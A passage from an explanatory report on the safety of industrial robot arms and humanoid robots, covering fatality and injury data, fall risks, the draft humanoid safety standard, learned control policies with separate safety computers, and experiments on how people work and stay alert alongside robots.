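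If nobody needs to work beside the arm, a fence mainly takes up floor space, and the robot can run at full speed without stopping for passers-by. An employer therefore gains from removing the fence only if the job needs frequent contact between person and robot, though interviews can't show how many firms reason this way. A buyer who keeps the fence may still have good reasons to choose a light arm, such as its price or how easily staff can program it.

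### What the deaths and injuries show

The most detailed count of deaths comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description. He found 41 deaths. In 34 deaths the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 the robot touched the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The register records the type of maintenance for 17 of these deaths, and 12 of the 17 happened while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

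Such counts are rough because they depend heavily on how researchers search and what they count as a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, and Layne believes his own search missed some deaths. His count stayed steady, with 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot probably fell, though the study has no count of American robots to confirm it.

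In 1979 an arm that fetched parts at a US car plant struck a worker and kept working for half an hour before anyone found him. No device detected him and triggered a protective stop, and nobody was there to press an emergency button. In 1984 a man skipped the maintenance procedure and walked into a die-casting cell without shutting down or locking out the robot. No interlock stopped it when he entered.

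In other cases the machine started while the victim was on it or close to it. An injection-moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. A driverless forklift restarted and crushed someone who was removing debris from it. A stopped robot may be waiting for a signal, and clearing the obstruction can trigger that signal. A robot is safe to touch only when it is locked out, and Layne notes that in these cases nobody had properly cut the power or locked the machine out.

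Later data cover injuries better than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe-injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly severing fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. Employers must report amputations, so these reports are bound to contain many. Still, the severed fingers suggest a weakness in the limits, because a scanner that detects legs near the floor may miss a hand reaching in from above. The study recommends guards and sensors that detect individual limbs.

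Most injuries are much milder. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) examined 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. About a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth from slips and falls. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power, so speed limits and stop buttons could not have prevented the injury.

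Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues tentatively credit safety standards and better technology, but without figures for robots or hours worked they can't rule out other causes, such as fewer people on the factory floor. They classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but their very broad definition included ordinary assembly, welding and material handling, so this share doesn't necessarily point to a danger from robots without fences. In over half the claims, they couldn't tell whether the robot had a cage.

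South Korea had the world's highest density of industrial robots in 2021, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents there between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators. One death in November 2023 drew attention abroad. A man in his 40s who worked for a robot installer was checking a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, in the south of the country, when its arm grabbed him and crushed him against a conveyor belt.

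The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) initially reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish the man from a box of peppers. A police official rejected this in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), saying "this wasn't a very sophisticated machine". Its sensors were meant to detect boxes, and security video showed the man approaching with a box, which probably triggered the robot. Police said early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine, according to Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

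Blaming "human error" leaves open which protection failed. If the arm reacted to the box as programmed, its sensor worked, but nothing kept it from moving with a person in reach. Neither news account mentions a fence, a gate or a stop button, so it is unclear whether the cell lacked such protection or the man had got past it. The maintenance procedure clearly failed, since he was within reach of an arm that could start by itself. He couldn't have tested a live sensor with the power locked out, but a slow manual mode exists for such work, in which the worker holds the switch.

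### When the job changes

An integrator can set fixed limits without predicting every movement of the arm. The separation distance is sufficient for any path the arm takes, as long as its speed and stopping time stay as the integrator assumed. In a cell where the same boxes arrive all day and people approach from one side, such limits can protect everyone without a supervisor watching.

A change in the job can make these limits unsafe without anyone noticing. Suppose the arm moving at 1 metre a second has to carry a heavier part, and its braking time rises from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. The safe distance grows from 1.19 to 1.82 metres, but the scanner still halts the arm at the old distance unless someone changes the setting. A sharper tool likewise makes the permitted contact speed too high. Employers are already reluctant to do a risk assessment, and the more varied the work, the more often someone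 has to repeat it.

Jams are a harder problem because they happen regularly, yet production plans often leave them out. If proper lockout takes 5 minutes and clearing the jam takes 20 seconds, a worker who follows the procedure six times a shift loses half an hour, while one who reaches in past a live arm loses 2 minutes. The employer can allow for lockout time in the production target, or pay the integrator to move the sensors and the spots where parts stick so that workers can reach them from outside the fence.

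## Humanoid robots: why a stop button is not enough

A humanoid robot is roughly the size of a person, with two arms and usually two legs. Makers choose this shape because factories and warehouses were designed for people, with steps, narrow aisles and shelves at arm's height. A machine of the same shape could move from one job to another without changes to the site. But it is harder to control than a robot arm. It can fall over when it loses power, and if it does many jobs, it needs software that learns its movements from examples, so no engineer has specified those movements in advance.

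### Cutting the power makes it fall

A two-legged robot stays upright much as a person does, by constantly shifting its weight and moving its feet. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. An ordinary emergency stop ends by cutting that power, so it could make the robot unstable.

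Some humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds (91 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. In a rough calculation, the top of a stiff pole 1.8 metres tall that starts to topple from a lean of 5 degrees hits the floor about 1.3 seconds later at roughly 7 metres a second. That is nearly 30 times the speed limit for a robot arm in manual mode. A humanoid has joints and might fold up as it falls, but someone kneeling beside it would still have little more than a second to notice and get clear. Makers told Mint they knew of nobody a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, but that is weak reassurance while so few of these robots work near people.

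Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has several times changed how its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, stops. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller, so a device meant to protect people created a new danger. Agility later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

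A category 1 stop works well when someone presses the button because a colleague has walked into the robot's path, but less well when the robot itself has failed, because the stop depends on the battery, the leg motors and the balancing software. David Brandt, technology chief at Universal Robots, says that a power cut, a defect or a software error can each cause a fall. He adds in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that reliability falls as the number of parts grows, because the chances of each part working are multiplied together. If each motor has a 99.9% chance of lasting a month, the chance that all of them last is 99.4% for an arm with 6 motors and 97% for a humanoid with 30.

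Brandt's company sells robot arms, so he has a commercial reason to be sceptical of humanoids. His figure of about 200 independent movements for a typical humanoid also looks high compared with the 30 motors in Agility's newest model. The multiplication is still right, unless the maker adds backup parts that take over when others fail.

### Crouching, collapsing, rolling or keeping away

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) reports that it steps out of someone's way, stands still or sits down, depending on what its sensors detect. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) adds that it sits when a person comes very close. Sitting gives it less far to fall, which matters for a robot that weighs 128.8 kilograms by InfoCity's figure, far more than Mint reported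 earlier.

Sitting down takes time away from work. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) describes a 2025 demonstration in which an earlier Digit moved 66 totes (plastic storage bins) an hour. If people came close 40 times an hour, and the robot needed 15 seconds each time to sit down and get up again, it would lose 10 minutes and move 55 totes. A seated robot also blocks a narrow aisle, and a robot carrying a box has to keep hold of it while sitting down.

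The German robot maker Neura Robotics has prepared its 80-kilogram humanoid for losing its balance. Its founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should protect someone standing a metre or two away, but not someone whose foot is underneath. Staff then have to lift the robot, which may be damaged, before work can continue. The founder's account is also only a maker's claim, without published test results.

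Other makers leave out the legs. Dexmate, a Californian firm, keeps the weight low by putting the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder says the robot "will not fall". A heavy box held high and far out could still tip it, but losing power would not. A wheeled robot can't use stairs or cross rough ground, but this matters little in a warehouse with a flat floor. It can also keep the arms that do the actual work, so there is little reason to give it legs there. Legs make more sense on construction sites and in mines, where Noble Machines, another Californian firm, intends its two-legged robot to work. If the robot takes over work close to toxic chemicals or heavy machinery, fewer people need to be nearby, which lowers the risk of it falling on someone.

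The remaining option is to keep people away from the robot. Agility Robotics says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, objected in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20-foot walled area. Those enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. The ability to walk is also of little use in a robot that never leaves its enclosure.

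Without walls, the robot needs open floor around it. The distance formula for robot arms gave 1.19 metres for an arm moving at 1 metre a second. If a humanoid walks at that speed and takes a second to come to a controlled halt, the distance rises to 2.66 metres. A cautious integrator would add the robot's height in case it then topples, which makes about 4.5 metres. Few warehouse aisles are that wide, so the robot would stop for everyone who walked past. Crouching reduces the height to be added, which probably makes it the most promising option for a robot that must have legs.

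### A standard due in 2028

No ISO safety standard covers humanoid robots yet. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for one. According to the proposal, the standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

Agility proposed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, and ISO approved the project in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, says in the article that they aim to publish in about May 2028. By June 2026 the project had reached ISO's committee draft stage, in which committee members comment on the text. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia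 per evitare gli urti* reports that it was still at that stage in September, with a vote of 89 member countries to come. The German standards body DIN lists it as a future European standard.

Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself, and Part 2, which has yet to be developed, will cover fitting robots into a particular workplace. In 2028, an integrator may therefore have no rules for the workplace, even though the manufacturer has rules for the robot. The draft also excludes robots that rely entirely on a remote operator to control their speed and direction, although a teleoperated humanoid can fall with the same force as any other.

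*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), published by Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This suits a technology that changes every year, but it also gives a good deal of freedom to manufacturers, who are well represented in the group. They have most of the experience with falling robots, so the committee would know less without them. Franklin notes that companies have to comply with a standard once customers or regulators ask for certification.

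### From an instruction to a movement

Balance is a problem even for a robot that repeats one fixed routine. A humanoid that switches between jobs is also harder to control, because its makers cannot write a separate program for every object and every position the object might be in. They instead use a learned control policy, which is software trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

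To train a humanoid robot, people typically steer it through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The computer then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's output resembles the recorded movements. Engineers often call the trained network a vision-language-action model.

Suppose a worker tells the finished robot to put the blue bin on the conveyor. The software converts the words and small patches of the camera image into numbers. The network combines them and produces more numbers, such as each joint's target angle for the next half second. Simpler controllers then drive the motors towards those angles, making about 1,000 adjustments a second in Digit 5, according to InfoCity. The camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

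No step in this cycle contains a rule about bins that an engineer could read and check. An engineer can print out a programmed arm's path before the shift, but a learned policy's path depends on the picture, and no two pictures are quite the same. Testing helps, but it can't cover every scene. If a scene varied in just 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the bin is wet or the lamp above it is on, there would be over a billion combinations, and trying them all at a minute each would take about 2,000 years.

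Mint describes traditional robots as "deterministic" and humanoids as "probabilistic", which is slightly misleading because a trained network can give the same output every time it gets exactly the same input. The uncertainty is about what it will do with an input nobody has tried, such as a bin with a torn label. Training on many examples usually makes the response sensible, but a safety engineer needs to know about the exceptions.

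Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes a trend among developers towards adding "world models", which predict what will happen next as well as generating the movement. A robot could in principle use such a prediction to reject a movement that would knock over a stack of boxes. But the prediction is also learned, so it can be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations.

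Many humanoids now at work depend less on such learning than their publicity suggests. Digit's operators map the work area in detail and set up a fixed sequence of tasks, and Automation World reports that the robot reads QR codes to find its position. This makes the robot more predictable but less versatile, and versatility was the reason for giving it a human shape.

### A second computer to overrule the first

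Manufacturers usually guard against unpredictable software with a separate safety layer. One computer runs the task, and a second, simpler one reads its own sensors and can override the first. On Agility's robots, the onboard safety computer intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

Such a layer is useful because it needs no information about the task. It compares measured values, such as hand speed, with limits. If the limit is 1 metre a second and the learned policy commands 3, the safety layer slows or stops the robot, regardless of why the network produced that command. An engineer can check this comparison completely, which nobody can do for the network.

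The engineer can also estimate how often the safety computer itself will fail. Automation World reports that Digit's meets "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Manufacturers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of the components. That calculation doesn't work for a learned policy, which can command a dangerous movement while every component works. A company could instead run the robots and count dangerous failures, but it would need about 3 million hours without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours. Agility had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026.

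A safety layer for a robot without a fence also has to detect people. A laser scanner on a fixed arm only has to detect that something has entered an area. A walking robot passes shelves, pallets and colleagues all day, and it could not do its work if it sat down for every pallet. Digit 5 therefore uses artificial intelligence to recognise people, so its safety layer partly depends on learned software too.

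Suppose this software misses one person in 10,000 encounters. A robot that meets 30 people an hour for 20 hours a day would miss someone about every 17 days, and a fleet of 150 would miss 9 people a day. Most of these misses would be harmless, because the robot would be doing something else or would detect the person a moment later. But the 65,000 hours of operation are little help in estimating the real rate, because the earlier robots worked behind barriers. Agility Robotics says it wants to measure how often its models fail and to keep monitoring them after delivery, which is sensible, but reliable figures on encounters with people can only come once robots and people share the floor.

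Even a perfect detector would leave the harder problem, which is that a robot can create a hazard using only permitted movements. Suppose a humanoid clearing a workbench puts a full bin down in front of a fire exit. The safety layer doesn't trigger, because the robot moves slowly, nobody is near and no joint exceeds its range. In the same way, a robot could place a heavy box on the edge of a shelf above a walkway, or stack a leaking container on top of food.

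An integrator can prevent some of these mistakes with fixed limits, for example by marking the area around the exit as forbidden. But someone has to think of each mistake first, and a firm that wants one robot for many jobs doesn't want to describe every job in that much detail. A second learned model could review the plan before the robot moves. It would catch some mistakes that nobody had listed and miss others, so it could add to the fixed limits but not replace them.

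Amit Goel, who works on robotics at the chip designer Nvidia, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and with much more context. He has a point, because a safety layer that only measures distances will often halt the robot needlessly. Yet engineers trust the safety layer because it is simple and separate, and each piece of context it takes from learned software makes it a little less simple and less separate.

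A stop button would not clear the exit, just as it would not clear a café doorway blocked by a delivery robot. A worker nearby needs a way to tell the robot to pick the bin up again and put it elsewhere. Agility has given its customers' staff a control panel for intervening on site, but an employer would also have to decide who may use such a panel and train them.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as preventing collisions and falls. Fewer dealt with standards or with cybersecurity and software, a category in which the review includes the reliability of AI-based control.

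### How many humanoids do paid work

Manufacturers shipped about 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but analysts disagree about what the robots are for. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites the market research firm IDC, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) cites IDC's competitor Smart Analytics Global. The last column below multiplies each firm's total by its share.

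| Analyst | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Share going to work | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Sellers | close to 25,000 | about 30% in "real-world work" | about 7,500 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 18% in manufacturing, warehousing and logistics | about 4,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic | about 19,100 | over 70% in "industrial and commercial" uses | about 13,400 |

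The first two figures are fairly consistent. Counterpoint puts another 19% in service and guidance, such as in shops, and adding these brings its total to about 8,000. Smart Analytics Global may classify many robots as "commercial" that the others count as entertainment, since Chinese firms rent out humanoids for performances. For factories and warehouses alone, Counterpoint's 4,000 is the most useful figure, but it counts deliveries and may include robots that are still in test rooms.

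A trial differs from regular production because the employer is still finding out whether to keep the robot, even though it may be handling real parts. BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used robots from Figure AI, a Californian start-up, for 11 months. They loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts before Figure retired them. BMW is now testing a different company's humanoid in Leipzig. Counterpoint Research reports that the Chinese maker Galbot has completed successful tests at the battery manufacturer CATL. By contrast, it reports that groups of AGIBOT's robots are already deployed on electronics and car-parts production lines.

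Digit has come furthest among the American robots. It has worked commercially since 2024 at a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO, and it now works at nine customer sites, including those of the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota in Canada. The volumes are small. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the GXO warehouse. At 66 totes an hour, that would take one robot about 1,500 hours, less than a full-time worker's year. Claims Journal reports that Agility, which makes Digit, had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million.

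At Schaeffler, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy. If this means that it needed help with one tote in 50, a robot moving 66 totes an hour would need help about every 45 minutes. If each intervention took 2 minutes, one attendant could in theory look after more than 20 robots. The number of robots per attendant greatly affects the cost. InfoCity reports a long-term rent of about $8,500 a month for Digit 5, or about $14 an hour if it works 20 hours a day. An attendant paid $25 an hour to watch only one robot would nearly triple that hourly cost.

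Digit 5 is not yet working among customers' staff. Agility plans early access for the first half of 2027, according to TecnoAndroid. The leading American makers each shipped only tens of robots in 2025, IT Brief Australia reported. IDC does not expect them to reach mass production until the end of 2028, according to its report *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). Tesla has begun building its Optimus humanoid on a production line but expects to sell it to other companies only from around the end of 2027. Hyundai Motor plans to bring the Atlas humanoid into its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, which has already led to a dispute with its union. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

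### A safety engineer's lawsuit

Until the standard arrives, many of the limits on a humanoid depend on its manufacturer's decisions. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also claims that the company had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

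Gruendel also alleges, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" the plan in the month it closed a large funding round. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and intends to show in court that his allegations are false. No ruling or settlement had been reported by October 2026.

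A company can have good reasons to change a safety plan, and an engineer with a poor record can still be right about a robot. The court may settle why Figure dismissed Gruendel without deciding how dangerous its robots were. Commercial pressure can also favour safety, since Agility expects to reach new markets with a robot that is safe without barriers. But if a safety engineer and a chief executive disagree about a limit, the chief executive normally wins. An engineer who works on robot arms can at least cite a published standard that customers expect the company to meet, while an engineer at a humanoid maker can cite only a committee draft. A factory that buys the humanoid may never learn about the disagreement.

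## What happens when people share control with a robot: experiments and workplace data

Delivery robots, factory arms and humanoids all sometimes need a person to step in, such as a supervisor at a screen or an operator with a stop button. Plans for using robots tend to assume that this person will be alert, know what to do and be free to do it. Psychologists have doubted this assumption for more than 40 years, and researchers have since tested parts of it in laboratories and workplaces.

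### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the control and people stood by in case something went wrong. In her account, a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator does what remains, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that both tasks get harder as the machine gets better.

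Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. Someone who has only watched a reliable machine for a long time may perform like a beginner again. Yet people usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

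The operator also needs to know how the process behaves, and people learn this by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought people would not retain what they learned only in a classroom. She feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled operator has to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to a failing machine by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

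Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could pay effective attention for at most about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a firm installed a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than people, even an attentive operator can't verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

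An attendant whose robot needs help every 45 minutes gets about ten chances to practise in an eight-hour shift. If the robot needed help only once in 200 working hours, the attendant would get about ten chances a year. With ten equally common kinds of fault, the attendant would see each kind about once a year instead of about once a day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

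She based her argument on other people's experiments and on experience of industrial plants, and it applies to some robots better than others. She accepted that a machine should shut itself down if this is simple and cheap, as it is for a fenced robot arm. Pressing the arm's stop button takes no skill, but people need skill to find the fault and restart the arm safely. They also need it to deal with a humanoid that might fall over or a robot that has stopped halfway through lifting a patient.

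Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Fifteen minutes of manual work would be about 3% of an eight-hour shift. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

### Checking a robot that is usually right

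People who work alongside a robot all day might stay more alert than people who only wait for it to fail. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students, who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad solder joints. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each board they looked at and for how long.

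About half the students worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and showed them its red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. They marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the pictures, then left 5 of the last 24 unmarked.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those 5 defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. But both groups looked at around 90% of each board, reported similar effort and said they felt responsible for the result. They also took about the same time, so an employer who tracked how long inspectors spent on each board would not have noticed a problem. Cymek and colleagues think the students who worked with the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what they saw in it.

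In this experiment, the human check added less safety than a designer would have calculated from how carefully people work alone. The supposed robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. Students working alone missed 15% of those five, so if students had searched just as carefully after the robot, only 0.8% of all defects would have escaped both checks. Students checking after the robot actually missed 34% of those five, so 1.8% would have escaped. The combination was still much better than a person working alone, who missed about 20% of defects over the whole experiment.

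The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The difference was about one defect per student, in a small sample. The reported p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the robot had no effect, is 0.029. It appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the same statistic gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The red marks may also have drawn the students' eyes away from unmarked defects, which would be a problem with the display rather than with motivation.

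Other experiments give mixed results. Cymek and colleagues describe earlier work in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls just as well with a robot partner as alone. *Idle Minds* reports several experiments with AI teammates, in which the effect on people's effort varied. The effect could be larger at work than in a laboratory, because inspectors do the job for months and nobody is studying them. It could also be smaller, because inspectors hear about faulty boards that reach customers, whereas the students got no feedback.

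A firm could make the machine fail more often to keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it. The firm could instead hide the robot's marks until the inspector has finished searching. This might add little time, since the students searched for just as long with the marks as without them.

### Who plans the work

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. But in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) varied who assigned the tasks in a small team and found that people don't want every kind of control.

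Twenty-four people recruited around a university campus each worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter. The team had to fetch eight kits of Lego parts and build them into a model. The robot could fetch but not build. Each participant did the job under three conditions, in an order that varied: the participant assigned all the tasks, the participant chose only their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest, or the robot's scheduling software assigned everything. The robot always decided the sequence of the tasks. The average times were as follows.

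| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| The participant and the robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The team finished almost six minutes sooner when the robot assigned everything. About four-fifths of this saving was planning time. Participants drew up a full plan only once, on paper, and would probably have become quicker with practice. In a factory that used the same plan for weeks, planning time would hardly matter, leaving a saving of about a minute on a job that took nearly ten minutes.

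Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. One participant said that planning for three was "a headache". Participants who had a choice also gave themselves 11 to 12% more work than the robot gave them. However, one participant found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

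The researchers repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's place, who pretended to make the plans that the software produced. Participants' ratings then depended much less on how much their colleague decided. They also trusted and respected the human colleague more. People may have seen little use in a slow robot that only fetched boxes, and valued it more once it also did the planning.

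The participants gave up control of a puzzle for about 15 minutes, with no job or pay at stake. The software also had unusually good information, because the experimenters had timed each participant at each task. Scheduling software in a factory may have no data on a worker's sore wrist or a batch of parts that fits badly. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which experienced operators sometimes used rules of thumb to make better plans than optimisation software. Their experiment also dealt only with decisions made before work began, and someone who gladly lets a robot plan the work may still want to be able to stop the robot.

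### Who sets the pace

Control over when to start the next piece of work mattered more to people. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023), 20 people each worked with a two-armed collaborative robot to fill boards with coloured tiles. The person filled one row and the robot the other, and facing tiles had to match. The person had to count small signs on the back of each tile before placing it, so the person's part always took longer than the robot's.

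Everyone did ten boards under each of three arrangements, with 90 seconds for each board:

- The person chose which slot to fill next, and the robot followed with a matching tile.
- The robot chose, and worked one tile ahead so that the person never had to wait.
- The robot chose, but waited for the person to place a tile before it started on the next one.

Participants then filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. They reported less of all five kinds of strain when they led than when the fast robot led, and they worked slightly faster, taking 6.8 seconds per tile instead of 7.5. Slowing the robot down reduced only mental demand and time pressure, and raised the time to 8.5 seconds per tile.

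Part of the relief may have come from having less to watch. When the person led, they could ignore the robot because the board showed which colour went where, but when the robot led, they had to look at the colour and position of each tile it had placed. A worker who sets the pace but also has to supervise the robot might therefore feel less relief.

Van Dijk and colleagues note that their result conflicts with Gombolay's, and suggest that people accepted the robot's lead in the Lego experiment because it clearly saved time. The type of control probably matters too, because planning a team's work takes effort, while choosing when to pick up the next tile takes almost none. An employer could use both findings by letting software propose who does what and letting each worker decide when to start the next piece.

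A later experiment supports the finding on pace. *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024) reports on 25 people who did an assembly task with the same type of robot at low and high speed. At high speed they believed they could work faster and be more productive, but they also felt a higher workload. This experiment varied the robot's speed, whereas Van Dijk and colleagues varied only the timing of its movements. An employer who asked staff only whether the faster robot made them more productive would get a favourable answer but would not learn that they also felt a higher workload.

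Van Dijk's 20 participants spent only fifteen minutes with each arrangement, so the experiment can't show what happens at the end of an eight-hour shift. Twelve of them had at least a master's degree, and nobody risked losing a bonus or getting a warning for falling behind. Workplace studies can include such pressures, but it is harder to tell what caused their results.

### Surveys, case studies and warehouses

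Eurofound's 2024 study combined survey data with case studies of firms that use robots. In the surveys, robot use was associated with more intense work, more surveillance and less autonomy for workers. In the case studies, the researchers attributed such effects to management choices rather than to the robots.

Both findings can be true. Suppose ten firms buy the same robot. Eight raise their production targets and start recording each worker's pace, while two keep the old targets and let staff decide when the robot brings the next part. A survey would reflect what most firms did and find that work was, on average, more intense in firms with robots. A researcher who visited all ten would find that the difference came from management's decisions, and that the eight firms could have chosen differently.

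The survey results may also reflect which firms buy robots. Firms where work is already intense may be more likely to buy them, and an association in survey data can't rule this out. Case studies have their own bias, since firms that let researchers in may treat their staff better than average. Robots also influence managers' choices by making some options easier. A warehouse robot's software has to track when each shelf arrives and leaves, so recording how fast the worker empties the shelf takes almost no extra work.

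Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers in 16 warehouses of a single American online retailer, so differences between companies can't explain the results. The workers all did the same work, but some warehouses moved the goods with robots, some with conveyor belts and some with carts that workers pulled by hand.

Workers at the robot sites reported less authority to make decisions than those at the cart sites, less use of their skills and less support from supervisors and colleagues. They were also less satisfied and more worried about losing their jobs. Their answers were similar to those from the conveyor sites. This fits how warehouse robots work, since the robot chooses the route, does the hauling and, like a conveyor, sets the pace at which work reaches people. Kowalski adds that the robots can monitor productivity and errors, and alert workers to mistakes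 that may lead to a formal talk about poor performance.

The retailer did not assign the technologies to sites at random, so the robot sites may differ in other ways, such as their age or location. Its managers may also have set different targets there, which would again be a management choice. But the survey makes it harder to argue that people who work with robots report worse jobs only because worse employers buy robots. The robots also help workers, who no longer have to walk for miles, lift as much or remember where everything is.

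### Fewer serious injuries, more strains

Warehouse robots seem to have prevented some injuries and caused others. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) found 40% fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University, where Greenwood teaches, reports the same two figures in *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025).

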